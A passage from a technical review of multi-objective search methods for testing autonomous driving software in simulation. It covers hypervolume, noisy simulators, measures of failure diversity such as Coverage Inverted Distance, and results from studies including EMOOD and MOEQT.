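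A surrogate model can replace some of the simulations. One of the methods that Sorokin and colleagues test in *SimFusion* uses a model to predict the objective values, and simulates a scenario only if the prediction is too uncertain to tell whether the run passes or fails. Suppose a run fails when the distance is under 1 metre and the model's typical error is 0.3 metres. A predicted distance of 1.8 metres counts as a pass without simulation, but a run predicted at 1.1 metres could be a failure, so it is simulated. The resulting front contains both measured and predicted values.

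Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, go further and run no simulations until the search ends. They test driving and parking software trained by trial and error, and use logs from that training to teach a small neural network to predict how likely each scenario is to cause a failure. Their two objectives are this predicted likelihood and the scenario's difference from those already selected. Neither measures severity, and a scenario on the front with a high predicted likelihood may not cause a failure when it is simulated.

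Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, replaces the population with a learner that acts during the run, for example by steering another car. With several objectives, each step returns several rewards. The learner can add them up with weights, which brings back the problems of fixed weights, or learn several strategies for different trade-offs. Training produces a way to generate scenarios, which the tester still has to run.

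### Scoring a front by hypervolume

Hypervolume is the usual single number for comparing the fronts that different searches return. It is the size of the region of objective values that a front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point, which must be worse than any value on the front.

For the parking runs A, B and C, take a distance of 1.2 metres and a speed of 0 as the reference point. On a plot of speed against distance, the dominated region looks like a staircase. Between 0.2 and 0.5 metres, only A passed at least that close, so the stair is as high as A's speed. B sets the height from 0.5 to 1.0 metres, and C sets it from 1.0 to 1.2:

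0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.24 + 0.70 + 0.52 = 1.46.

With three objectives the region is a volume, and with more it has no everyday name.

Adding F raises the hypervolume to about 1.51, and replacing B with F gives 1.48, so NSGA-II's deletion of B reduced it by only about 0.03. Adding D or E doesn't change the hypervolume, because B dominates both. E is a failure under the 0.8-metre parking requirement, so a search can find more failures without increasing the hypervolume.

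The choice of reference point can change which search scores higher. Suppose one search returned only A and B and another returned only C. With the reference point at 1.2 metres, the first scores 1.22 and the second 0.52. At 2.0 metres, the first scores 2.34 and the second 2.60, because the more distant reference point widens the area credited to C's high speed. Published hypervolumes can therefore be compared only if they use the same reference point and scale the objectives the same way.

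Hypervolume also ignores the inputs. The score would be 1.46 whether runs A, B and C came from three different kinds of encounter or from one pedestrian whose timing varied slightly. In this example, a high score means that the search found good combinations of speed and closeness, so it measures criticality.

Hypervolume can be used to decide when to stop a search, as well as to compare fronts. Bartlett and colleagues compare the current hypervolume with its value ten generations earlier. If the two differ by less than 0.000005, their tool stores one scenario from the front and starts again elsewhere. It stores either the scenario with the highest predicted chance of failure or the knee point, which offers the best compromise between that chance and being different from the scenarios already stored.

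### When the same scenario gives a different result

NSGA-II normally simulates each scenario once and keeps the result, so a noisy simulator can mislead the search. Suppose harmless scenarios look like crashes in one run out of 30. If the search tries 100 of them, the chance that at least one looks like a crash is 1 − (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or about 97%. That scenario may well have the smallest distance in the population, in which case nothing dominates it and it has an infinite crowding distance. It can then survive for generations, win tournaments and fill the population with harmless offspring.

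One remedy is to simulate each scenario several times and average the results, but each run took Klikovits and Arcaini one to two minutes. In a search of 1,000 scenarios, running each one five times would add 4,000 runs, or roughly 67 to 133 hours. They instead use k-nearest-neighbour averaging, in which the algorithm averages each new result with those of the most similar scenarios it has already run. If a run shows a gap of 0.1 metres but nine neighbours average 2 metres, the algorithm records 1.8 metres. It excludes scenarios whose inputs differ from the new one's by more than a set limit. However, averaging may also hide a real failure that occurs only in a narrow range of inputs.

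They tested this on their stop-sign scenario, where the search minimises both the distance between the cars and the other car's speed, so it looks for close, avoidable encounters rather than severe ones. Every method got 500 simulations, which allowed 10 rounds for the search that ran each scenario five times and 50 for the search with no noise correction. They calculated hypervolume from 30 re-runs of each reported scenario. On this measure, averaging over 50 scenarios gave better fronts than running each scenario five times, in both the two-input and four-input versions of the problem. But it did no better than the search with no correction, and its lead over repetition vanished when they doubled the population and kept the same number of simulations.

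The clearer benefit was more accurate reporting. In the two-input problem, averaging over 50 scenarios gave values closer to those from the 30 re-runs than an uncorrected search did. A tester would have a better idea of how dangerous the reported scenarios are, even if they are no more dangerous than the ones an uncorrected search finds.

*Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise* (2023) proves that a simple relative of NSGA-II can find the whole front of a standard test problem about as fast with a little noise as without it, provided it measures each solution only once. If it measures every solution again in each round, even slight noise can make the search impractically slow. The test problem is easy because its objectives are the number of ones and the number of zeros in a string of bits, so every string lies on the front. The noise flips a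 bit before the measurement, so a noisy result cannot dominate an accurate one. In a driving simulator, it can, and this misleads the search.

Later studies suggest that the problem is common. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, re-ran random scenarios in five set-ups built on the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Depending on the set-up, 4% to 68% of scenarios gave noticeably different objective values when repeated, and 1% to 74% changed between pass and fail. In one case, a car that had driven normally in an earlier run left the road, entered a parking lot and hit a building. A random search that ran each scenario several times and kept the worst result found 12 to 888 more failures than one that ran each scenario once. Some of that gain comes simply from giving each scenario more chances to fail, and the figure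 doesn't measure how severe the failures were.

Whether a scenario passes or fails can depend on the simulator. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios might change their verdict between runs in CARLA, while none did in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. A simulator that always gives the same verdict can still be wrong. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues ran the same scenarios in a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator and got the same verdict for 78.5% of scenarios with one driving system and 62.3% with another. Most of that agreement was on passes, and the two simulators agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. The low-fidelity simulator missed failures more often than it reported false ones.

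Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, make this disagreement a search objective. Their search looks for road shapes on which lane-keeping software drifts out of its lane. It runs each road in two simulators, maximises the drift in both, minimises the difference between them, and rewards roads unlike those it has already stored. The researchers then ran a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and accepted only those that failed every time. About 70% passed this check, compared with 47% for searches that used a single simulator. The best pair of simulators reached 99% on one driving system, while another pair reached only 55% on the same system. Single-simulator searches generally found more failures in total, and the check measures whether a failure is repeatable, not how severe it is.

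Testers can also shorten a failing test after the search. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, remove parts of the test and keep a shorter version only if repeated runs show the same kind of failure. The shorter tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they left out stretches in which chance events could change the course of the run. They tested the method on a lift controller, a mobile robot and a robot arm, but not on cars or ships.

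### How much of a known front does a search find?

A tester usually can't say how much of the front a search has missed, because that would require simulating everything. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) used problems small enough to do that. It tested models that classify images, detect whether two questions mean the same thing, and write computer code, rather than vehicles. The search damages the inputs in four ways (for images, noise, blur, brightness changes and coarse pixels), each at one of six levels including none. The researchers evaluated all 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.

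One objective is the drop in the model's performance over a whole set of test inputs, and the other is how closely the damaged inputs resemble the originals. The drop measures how often the model goes wrong, so it is closer to a failure rate than to the severity of any one failure. Across the eight pairings of test set and similarity measure, the true fronts contained 12 to 30 combinations.

NSGA-II had to evaluate between 35.8% and 89.3% of all combinations to find the complete front. A search in random order would need to evaluate 92% to 97% of them, on average, to find a complete front of 12 to 30 members, so NSGA-II was far quicker in its best case but saved very little in its worst. For comparison, the search in the parking study ran about 13% as many simulations as its grid had points, though it could also pick values between the grid points.

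The researchers also scored how early each method found the front, on a scale where random order gets about 0.5 and higher is better. NSGA-II scored between 0.65 and 0.73 and was best in three of the eight cases. In the other five, the best method was a search that optimised only the lower of the two objective values, either by moving step by step to better neighbours or by breeding new combinations from good ones. These searches can do well because every combination they try counts towards the score, including those that rank low on that single value.

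A search that maximised only the performance drop scored 0.19 to 0.38, worse than random order, because it kept returning to heavily damaged inputs and missed the subtle failures at the other end of the front. A search that maximised only similarity scored 0.61 to 0.77. Its best score was higher than any NSGA-II achieved, so in at least one case it recovered the front sooner than NSGA-II, even though it ignored failure. This happens when much of the front lies among lightly damaged inputs, which a similarity search visits first.

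Arif and colleagues chose NSGA-II's settings by trying 64 versions on the same four test sets they used for the comparison. The best version had a population of 110, larger than the 10 to 40 common in the driving studies above, and a crossover setting that spreads offspring widely. NSGA-II would probably do somewhat worse on a new problem with no known front to tune against.

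## How is the diversity of the failures found measured?

Hypervolume depends only on the objective values, so a tester who wants varied failures needs another measure, and must first decide what should vary. Suppose a search of the parking system returns 50 runs in which the car hits the pedestrian. The runs may differ in their inputs (the two speeds and the moment the pedestrian starts to walk), in the paths of the car and the pedestrian, in the geometry of the crash (whether the pedestrian met the bumper or the door), or in the cause. Failures with very different inputs can share one cause. For example, if the software always detects pedestrians half a second late, that flaw can produce collisions throughout the failure region.

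Zhang and colleagues, following the car industry's safety standards, define a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a system to fail, such as a coding error. They distinguish it from a functional insufficiency, a design weakness that causes trouble only under a triggering condition, such as glare that keeps the camera from seeing the vehicle ahead. Most diversity measures compare what a tester can easily record rather than these causes. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, lists studies that measure diversity by the number of failure types, the number of clusters, or the variation in speeds and in gaps between vehicles, none of which shows how severe the failures were.

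### Distances between inputs

The simplest measures treat each failure as a point in the search space. For n failures x₁ to xₙ, the mean pairwise distance is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, summed over all pairs,

where ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is usually the Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Because speeds and times have different units, testers normally rescale each input so that its range runs from 0 to 1.

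Rescaling each parameter by its range can change which of two failures is farther from a given failure. Suppose that in one parking failure the pedestrian walks at 1 metre per second and starts after 2 seconds. In a second failure the pedestrian starts 1 second later, and in a third they walk 0.6 metres per second faster. In raw numbers, the second failure is farther from the first (1.0 against 0.6). After dividing by the study's ranges of 5 seconds and 1.5 metres per second, the third is twice as far from the first as the second is (0.4 against 0.2). If the tester had let the start time vary only from 1 to 3 seconds, the second would be farther away again (0.5 against 0.4).

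A measure's name doesn't always match its formula. For example, the "Euclidean diversity" that Neelofar and Aleti (2023) use in *Towards Reliable AI* averages the absolute differences between rescaled features, which is not a straight-line distance.

Mean pairwise distance can also be higher for failures bunched at opposite ends of a range than for failures spread evenly across it. On a single input, four failures at 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a mean pairwise distance of 0.67, while four at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 have a mean of 0.56.

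Klikovits, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*, list properties that a good diversity measure should have. Adding a test should never lower it, and adding a copy of an existing test should not change it. The mean distance between pairs of failures lacks the first property. For failures at 0 and 1 it is 1.0, and adding a failure at 0.5 lowers it to 0.67. The sum of the distances has the first property but not the second, since adding a copy of the failure at 1 raises it from 1 to 2. The paper also describes Weitzman's method, which was designed around such properties but is slow to compute.

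During a search, testers often use the distance from a candidate to the nearest member of an archive A of earlier tests:

d(x, A) = the smallest ‖x − a‖ over all a in A.

In the diversified version of NSGA-II that Sorokin and colleagues tried on the parking system, a scenario enters the archive only if this distance exceeds 0.29. The threshold makes the size of the archive depend on the order of discovery. Suppose a search finds failures at 0, 0.2 and 0.4 on one input. If it finds them in that order, it stores the ones at 0 and 0.4. If it finds the one at 0.2 first, it stores only that one, because the other two are too close to it. Sorokin and colleagues add scenarios one at a time because this worked better in their preliminary experiments than adding a whole round at once, which also lets near-copies from the same round enter together.

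Many tests of lane-keeping software vary only the shape of the road, and a road is not a short list of numbers. Some testers describe each road as a set of segments and use Jaccard similarity, the number of segments that two roads share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, with 1 − J as the distance.

If one road consists of a straight, a gentle left and a sharp right, and another of a straight, a gentle left and a gentle right, they share two of the four distinct segments, so J is 0.5. Because sets have no order, two roads with the same segments in a different order have a distance of 0, even though a sharp right is harder to drive after a straight, where the car is going fast, than after a bend.

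The Levenshtein distance takes order into account by counting the changes needed to turn one road's sequence of angles into the other's. The Fréchet distance compares the curves themselves. If a car drives along each road, and the drivers choose their speeds to keep the largest gap between them as small as possible, the distance is the size of that gap. It changes if one of the roads is rotated on the map, even though the driving stays the same. Klikovits and colleagues set out to compare 47 measures of road diversity, most of which pair a distance of this kind with a way of combining the distances into one number.

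Sorokin and colleagues note two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about random search. In tests of pedestrian detection, a genetic algorithm found more diverse failures than random search, as measured by average Euclidean distance. Random search produced more diverse tests than NSGA-II in a study of lane keeping that used Jaccard similarity. The studies differed in system, algorithm and measure, so the disagreement cannot be attributed to any one of these.

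### Clusters of trajectories

Inputs describe a situation before the software reacts. A tester can compare what the vehicles did by using their trajectories, which are their positions recorded over time. Bartlett and colleagues collect the trajectories of all failing runs and compress them with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many related numbers with a few that keep most of the variation. They then group the runs with K-means, which sorts points into K clusters around K centres, and count each cluster as one kind of failure.

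This gives them two scores. One is the number of clusters that contain at least one of a method's failures, which they call its unique failures. The other is entropy, which measures how evenly the failures are spread over the clusters:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the failures in cluster i. Dividing H by ln K gives a value between 0 (all failures in one cluster) and 1 (the same number in each). Suppose there are four clusters. Ten failures split 7, 1, 1 and 1 have a normalised entropy of 0.68, and ten split 5, 5, 0 and 0 have 0.5.

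Normalised entropy can fall when a search finds a new kind of failure. Ten failures split evenly over two clusters score 1.0. If an eleventh failure is of a third kind and the tester now uses three clusters, the score drops to 0.85. Entropy also drops when a search finds many more failures of a kind it already has, while the number of clusters stays the same, so entropy and the cluster count can rank methods differently.

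Both scores depend on K. Bartlett and colleagues choose it with the silhouette score, which compares a run's average distance to its own cluster (a) with its average distance to the nearest other cluster (b):

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

An average silhouette score close to 1 means tight, well-separated clusters. They increase K, the number of clusters, only if the score improves by at least 20%, so that noise doesn't create extra kinds of failure. If the average is 0.50 with two clusters and 0.58 with three, a 16% improvement, they would report two kinds of failure, whereas a tester who required only a 10% improvement would report three from the same runs. The silhouette score is also undefined for a single cluster, so a tester who relies on it alone can never conclude that all the failures are of one kind. Sorokin and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier cluster-based measure because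 the tester must supply the number of clusters and it is unclear how to choose it.

How the data is prepared also affects the clusters. Because runs differ in length, Bartlett and colleagues pad the shorter trajectories with zeros. If two cars follow the same path but one crashes early, its trajectory ends in a row of zeros and may be placed in a different cluster.

Clustering at least keeps near-copies from inflating the count of failures. *Dynasto* (2026) tests driving software by varying both the starting conditions and the behaviour of other traffic. The researchers removed duplicate failures, clustered the rest, and watched videos of the runs in the clusters from their own method. This manual check can show whether a cluster means anything to a person.

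Varied inputs don't guarantee varied trajectories. Bartlett and colleagues clustered the inputs as well as the trajectories. In their self-driving-car test, an earlier tool's failures had slightly more input entropy than their own method's (62 against 57) but less than half the trajectory entropy (34 against 72).

### The geometry of the crash

Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, compare scenarios only at the most critical moment, when the ego vehicle and the other vehicle are closest, because a whole trajectory includes a lot of uneventful driving. They record two angles at that moment. The heading difference θ is the angle between the directions in which the two vehicles point, and it separates a head-on crash from a rear-end one. The angular position φ is the direction of the other vehicle as seen from the ego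 vehicle, and it shows whether the contact is at the front, side or rear.

For two scenarios, Δθ and Δφ are the differences between these angles, taken the shorter way around the circle, so that 170° and −170° are 20° apart. The dissimilarity of the two scenarios is

d = √(w₁Δθ² + w₂Δφ²),

with the angles in radians and, in their experiments, both weights set to 0.5. They suggest a smaller w₁ for motorways, where heading differences matter less. The diversity of M scenarios is the mean over all pairs:

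Q = 1 / (M(M − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i, j).

The following crashes illustrate the calculation.

| Crash | θ | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 180° | 0° |
| Ego vehicle drives into the side of a crossing car | 90° | 0° |
| Another car hits the ego vehicle from behind | 0° | 180° |

The head-on crash is 1.11 from the crossing crash and 3.14 from the rear-end crash, and the crossing and rear-end crashes are 2.48 apart, so Q, the mean of these distances, is 2.25. If the search also finds a crash in which a car from the right hits the ego vehicle's side (θ = 90°, φ = −90°), Q falls to 1.83. Q would fall to the same value if the search instead found an exact copy of the head-on crash. Because Q measures only how far apart the crashes are on average, a tester also needs the number of distinct geometries.

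Javanmardi and colleagues used the angles to check a search that separated its scenarios only by their inputs, which were the two vehicles' entry times and the other vehicle's speed. At an intersection, one run of that search returned six scenarios with only two crash geometries. In four, the front of the ego vehicle hit the other car's side, and in two there was a possible impact on the ego vehicle's side. At a roundabout, it returned nine scenarios, and eight had nearly the same geometry. Two crashes counted as similar if d was at most 0.3, which allows φ to differ by up to about 24 degrees when the headings match.

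In these experiments the ego vehicle followed a fixed path at 5 metres per second, and no driving software reacted to the other car. The experiments therefore show that different inputs can lead to the same kind of crash, but not whether the same fault caused those crashes. Q also doesn't take speed into account. A head-on crash at 10 metres per second and another at 30 have a dissimilarity of zero, although the second has nine times the impact energy.

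### Maps of readable features

Another approach is to choose a few features that a person can understand, divide the range of each into steps, and place every test in the resulting grid. *DeepHyperion*, a tool by Zohdinasab and colleagues, builds such maps for roads from features such as smoothness and complexity. A tester can then compute

coverage = cells that contain at least one failure / all cells.

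An empty part of the map shows in plain terms what the tests have missed, such as winding roads with gentle bends, but the tester has to choose good features first. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) left *DeepHyperion* out of its comparison because the researchers had neither suitable features for their test environments nor the expertise to design them.

Cell size matters as much here as the number of clusters does when trajectories are clustered. Forty failures can cover at most 40% of a map of 10 by 10 cells and 10% of one of 20 by 20. Two almost identical roads count as different if a cell boundary separates them, and two quite different roads count as one if they fall in the same cell.

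Some cells may also be impossible to fill, such as one for very smooth roads full of sharp turns, and these lower every method's score. Neelofar and Aleti deal with this in a related measure, which projects scenarios onto a plane and computes the share of the possible area that the tests occupy. They draw the boundary of that area to leave out combinations of features that are unlikely to occur together.

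A more basic objection, from Sorokin and colleagues, is that map coverage compares the failures a search found with everything that could be tested, rather than with the failures that exist. If the software fails in only 12 of 100 cells, a search that finds a failure in each of those 12 scores 12%, even though it has found every kind of failure the map can show.

### Coverage Inverted Distance

To measure what a search missed, a tester needs to know where the failures are. Sorokin and colleagues approximate this with a grid of simulations, as they did for the parking system, and use the scenarios that fail as a reference set Z. If A is the set of failures that a search found, Coverage Inverted Distance (CID) is the average distance from each known failure to the nearest one found:

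CID(A, Z) = (1 / |Z|) × Σ (distance from z to the nearest point of A), summed over all z in Z.

A lower average distance is better, and 0 means that the search found every failure in the reference set. The distance must be measured from each known failure to the nearest found one. If it were measured the other way, a search that found a single failure over and over could get a perfect score.

One illustration of CID uses a search space with two inputs, both running from 0 to 1, in which the failures form two separate regions. The reference grid has a step of 0.1 in each direction. CID is 0.163 when the search has found a handful of failures in each region, 0.237 when it has covered one region well and missed the other completely, and 0.084 when it has covered both well. Lower values are better, so the search that missed a region scores worst.

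CID has both of the properties that the mean and the sum of distances lack. A new failure can shorten the distance from a reference point to the nearest failure found but can't lengthen it, and a duplicate changes nothing. CID is undefined, however, for a search that found no failures.

The score also gives large failure regions more weight. If a small region holds 2 of 100 reference points, each 0.5 away from the nearest failure found, missing that region adds only 0.01 to the score, even if the region comes from the only fault of its kind.

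The main drawback is that the grid soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Even for the parking system's three inputs, Sorokin and colleagues report a running time of 43 hours in one place and 86.8 hours in another. They therefore present CID as a tool for researchers comparing search methods on small problems, not for testers who need to judge the tests of a new system. For larger problems, they suggest using mathematical test functions or replacing the simulator with a surrogate model, though the model's errors would then enter the reference set.

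A coarse grid can distort the score. Under the parking study's middle oracle, only 0.6% of scenarios fail, so a grid of 1,000 scenarios should contain about six failures. The same random search results had an average CID of 0.259 when measured against that grid and 0.171 when measured against the grid of 15,625 scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing, as long as the grid has a point in every separate failure region. They acknowledge that they couldn't verify this condition for the parking system, because a region smaller than the spacing could lie between grid points.

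An older measure by Nabhan and colleagues uses the same kind of grid and reports the percentage of known failures that lie within a fixed distance of a failure the search found. This percentage is easier to interpret than an average distance, but it depends on the cut-off the tester picks.

### Do diverse failures come from different faults?

Testers want varied failures mainly because they expect such failures to reveal more faults in the software. Neelofar and Aleti tested whether diversity measures rise and fall with the number of "bugs" in two existing test suites. One had 28,964 scenarios for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and the other had 5,639 roads for a lane-keeping system. About 45% of the scenarios in each suite failed. The researchers drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios, with the share of failures ranging from 5% to 75%, and computed the rank correlation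 between each measure and the number of failures.

- The "Euclidean" distance had a moderate to high positive correlation, but it was not statistically significant in both suites.
- Shannon's index, a normalised entropy computed on the test features, had a strong positive correlation in one suite and a negative one in the other.
- Standard deviation, and a measure based on how well a computer can compress the tests together, had no significant correlation in either suite.
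- The area that failing scenarios occupy on their own two-dimensional map had a very high and significant correlation in both.

The last result is weaker than it looks, because each "bug" in this study is a failing scenario, so 1,000 near-identical collisions would count as 1,000 bugs. The samples contained between 125 and 1,875 failures, and more failures will usually occupy more area whether or not they have different causes. Neelofar and Aleti also built the map from the features that best separate failing from passing scenarios, so the measure already depended on which tests failed. The area covered by all the tests on the map, failing or not, correlated only very weakly with the number of failures.

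*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) presents a method that generates road maps to cover as many kinds of situation as possible. The method raised coverage, which ranged from 38% to 68% of situations across a series of experiments, but coverage correlated only weakly with the percentage of runs that found a fault. Two sets of maps with about 37% coverage exposed at least one fault in 71.1% of runs, which left limited room for improvement. The percentage of runs that found a fault also doesn't show how many different faults they exposed.

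The evidence is somewhat better outside driving. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* reports that Aghababaeyan and colleagues found geometric diversity better than measures of a neural network's internal coverage at detecting faults on images. Geometric diversity grows with the volume that the inputs' feature vectors span. The result may not hold for driving, because images fed to a classifier have nothing like the chain of events that leads to a crash.

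Klikovits and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested the assumption that varied roads produce varied driving. They planned to test it on more than 97,000 roads with two driving agents, and Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2026) published the completed study under the same title. Even a strong link between roads and driving behaviour would leave untested whether varied behaviour exposes varied faults.

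The few studies that trace failures to their causes show that the number of failure types can differ widely from the number of causes. *DriveFuzz* (2022) presents a tool that mutates driving scenarios to provoke violations. Its developers replayed the recorded runs and traced the misbehaviour to 34 bugs, of which 18 were in the driving software Autoware, 13 in another driving program and 3 in the simulator. One bug often caused several kinds of misbehaviour. Every bug that made the car leave its lane also caused a collision, so counting types of violation would count each of those bugs at least twice.

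*Bug2Scenario* (2026) used *DriveFuzz* to run 1,000 scenarios, of which 169 failed. Those 169 runs had 259 failure labels: 150 for running a red light, 76 for leaving the lane, 23 for a collision and 10 for getting stuck. A manual check found 13 runs with the wrong combination of labels and 19 that were uncertain, so the researchers record the symptom of a failure separately from its mechanism.

Some researchers try to measure directly how varied the causes of failures are. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) represents each run as a chain from the scene to the ego vehicle's action to the violation, and measures the distance between these chains. The chain leaves out a car in the opposite lane that has no effect on the ego vehicle, whereas most input-based measures would count moving that car as a difference. In tests on Apollo, the method increased the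 diversity of violations by 134%, but the researchers scored diversity with the measure that their search was designed to maximise.

An independent check would need a collection of failures with known causes. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) found no such benchmark for driving violations, and cites recent work that could evaluate its tool on only eight real bugs. Many reported bugs concern documentation or the user interface and never affect the driving. For the rest, someone has to understand the bug and build a scenario that triggers it. The researchers also assume that each violation has a single cause. They argue that cars can drive up to 18,000 miles without a human taking over, so any one bug appears less than once in that distance and two independent bugs will almost never coincide. This argument holds for ordinary driving, but a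 search algorithm looks for the rare conditions that trigger bugs and may well find scenarios that trigger two at once.

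## What have multi-objective searches found in tests of road vehicles?

Researchers first used these searches on driver-assistance systems, which warn the driver or brake the car. In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues tested an industrial camera system that warns of pedestrians ahead. They varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed in PreScan, a commercial simulator. The search minimised three objectives: the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the zone that calls for a red alert, and the shortest time to collision.

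All three objectives measure criticality, not severity, and they hardly conflict, because a pedestrian whom the car hits head-on scores close to the minimum on each. They also don't depend on the software under test, because the system only gives warnings and both the car and the pedestrian keep a constant speed. A run therefore has the same objective values whether or not the system detects the pedestrian, so the search could find dangerous situations but could not favour those in which the system failed. Even so, in the examples that the researchers showed to their industrial partner, the system missed a pedestrian in the red zone or detected them just before the collision, and earlier manual tests had not included such cases.

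Each simulation took about two minutes, so a 150-minute search could run about 75. The researchers repeated each search 40 times. NSGA-II with a surrogate model, which skipped about a fifth of the simulations, reached a significantly higher hypervolume than random search from 30 minutes onwards. Its lead over plain NSGA-II was not statistically significant, although its worst run was much better than plain NSGA-II's worst run.

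Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, made severity an objective in testing an emergency braking system. Their search maximised the car's speed at impact and the system's certainty that it had detected a pedestrian, while keeping the pedestrian in or near the car's field of view. The first two objectives conflict when the software works, since the system should brake when it detects a pedestrian with high certainty. A test counted as a failure only if the system was more than 50% certain and the car still hit the pedestrian at over 30 kilometres per hour.

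One method alternates NSGA-II with a decision tree, a model that splits the search space by simple conditions on the inputs. It then searches only the parts where most runs so far have failed. In one example, 21% of the first 1,200 runs failed. The tree picked out curved roads with a radius of 10 metres or more and a pedestrian moving at 7.2 kilometres per hour or faster within a certain range of directions, and 69% of the 230 runs there failed. With the tree, the search found 78% more distinct failures than plain NSGA-II. All of these failures passed a severity threshold, but the count doesn't show how far above it they were.

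Narrowing the search in this way may reduce the variety of failures found. Based on the percentages in the first tree, more than a third of the failures found by then lay outside the chosen region, and the next rounds searched only inside it.

### Breaking several requirements at once

A driving system has to do more than avoid collisions, and the combination of requirements it breaks can be a clue to the cause. In 2021, Luo, Zhang and colleagues presented EMOOD, a search for such combinations, in *Targeting Requirements Violations of Autonomous Driving Systems by Dynamic Evolutionary Search*. They tested a prototype path planner from Mazda against seven requirements: possible steering angles, safe distance, the speed limit, red lights, lane keeping, smooth speed and smooth acceleration. Each requirement either holds or fails, so there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, including the one in which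 nothing fails.

EMOOD targets one combination of requirement violations at a time. If the target is a collision without speeding, for example, NSGA-III favours scenarios in which the car comes closer to other vehicles and stays further below the speed limit. After each round, EMOOD chooses a new target, preferring combinations that break many important requirements and subsets of combinations it has already found. It ranks a combination lower if the search failed to find a similar, larger one.

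The requirements conflict because the planner trades them off against each other. In one example, the car exceeds the speed limit to get ahead of a crossing vehicle and hits it anyway. The search uses Pareto fronts only to reach each target, and the tester receives a set of combinations with a scenario for each.

The researchers gave every method 20,000 scenarios and repeated each search ten times. The table shows the average number of combinations found per run.

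| Method | Overtaking (15 inputs) | Turning right (12 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 11.8 | 21.2 |
| NSGA-III, always trying to break all seven requirements | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| NSGA-III, targets in a fixed order of importance | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| EMOOD | 30.7 | 28.8 |

Random search did much better in the right-turn situation, which has a smaller search space. There, changing the target helped more than the choice of algorithm, since NSGA-III with a fixed target found only 1.6 more combinations than random search. Chance also affected the results, as an average EMOOD run on overtaking missed about a quarter of the 42 different combinations that the ten runs found together.

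Luo and colleagues call a combination more critical if it breaks more important requirements, so the most critical combination isn't necessarily the one that comes closest to harm. Their ranking puts impossible steering angles above unsafe distances, and it doesn't record how badly the car broke a requirement. In the highest-ranked combination for the right turn, the car exceeded the limit of 16.67 metres per second by just 0.15 metres per second, steered too sharply to avoid one vehicle and collided with another. The researchers then made the planner penalise speeding more heavily, and the car completed the same scenario without breaking any requirement. The combination helped the researchers find a useful repair, but one repaired scenario doesn't show that the planner became safer overall.

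In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Critical Scenario Generation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested Interfuser, a system that turns camera and laser-scanner data into driving commands, in the CARLA simulator. They tested whether the car avoided collisions and finished its route in time. Their tool, MOEQT, uses reinforcement learning to add a vehicle or pedestrian near the car up to six times during a run, choosing from 36 options. Its objectives are a short time to collision and a low percentage of the route completed.

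MOEQT varies the weights on the two objectives during training, so that one neural network learns to handle many trade-offs. It produces a single strategy for creating scenarios, not a Pareto front. The baselines were random choices and a learner that always weighted the two objectives equally. The table shows how many of 100 test runs on each road broke each requirement.

| Road | Collisions: random | Collisions: equal weights | Collisions: MOEQT | Route failures: random | Route failures: equal weights | Route failures: MOEQT |
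|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 25 | 33 | 24 | 66 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 24 | 54 | 75 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 34 | 30 | 99 | 82 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 22 | 55 |

MOEQT caused significantly more collisions than random choices on roads 1, 2 and 4, with no significant difference on the others. Wu and colleagues replayed the runs and found that Interfuser drove more cautiously on roads 3, 5 and 6, which have more complex layouts.

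The learner with equal weights never caused a collision, which is worse than choosing at random. The researchers suggest that it improved one objective at the expense of the other, and its 99 route failures on road 4 fit that explanation. The rewards may also have discouraged collisions, because a learner collects a reward at every step and an early collision ends the run. MOEQT used the same rewards, though, so they can't be the whole explanation. The researchers tried only one fixed weighting, and a heavier weight on collisions might have worked better.

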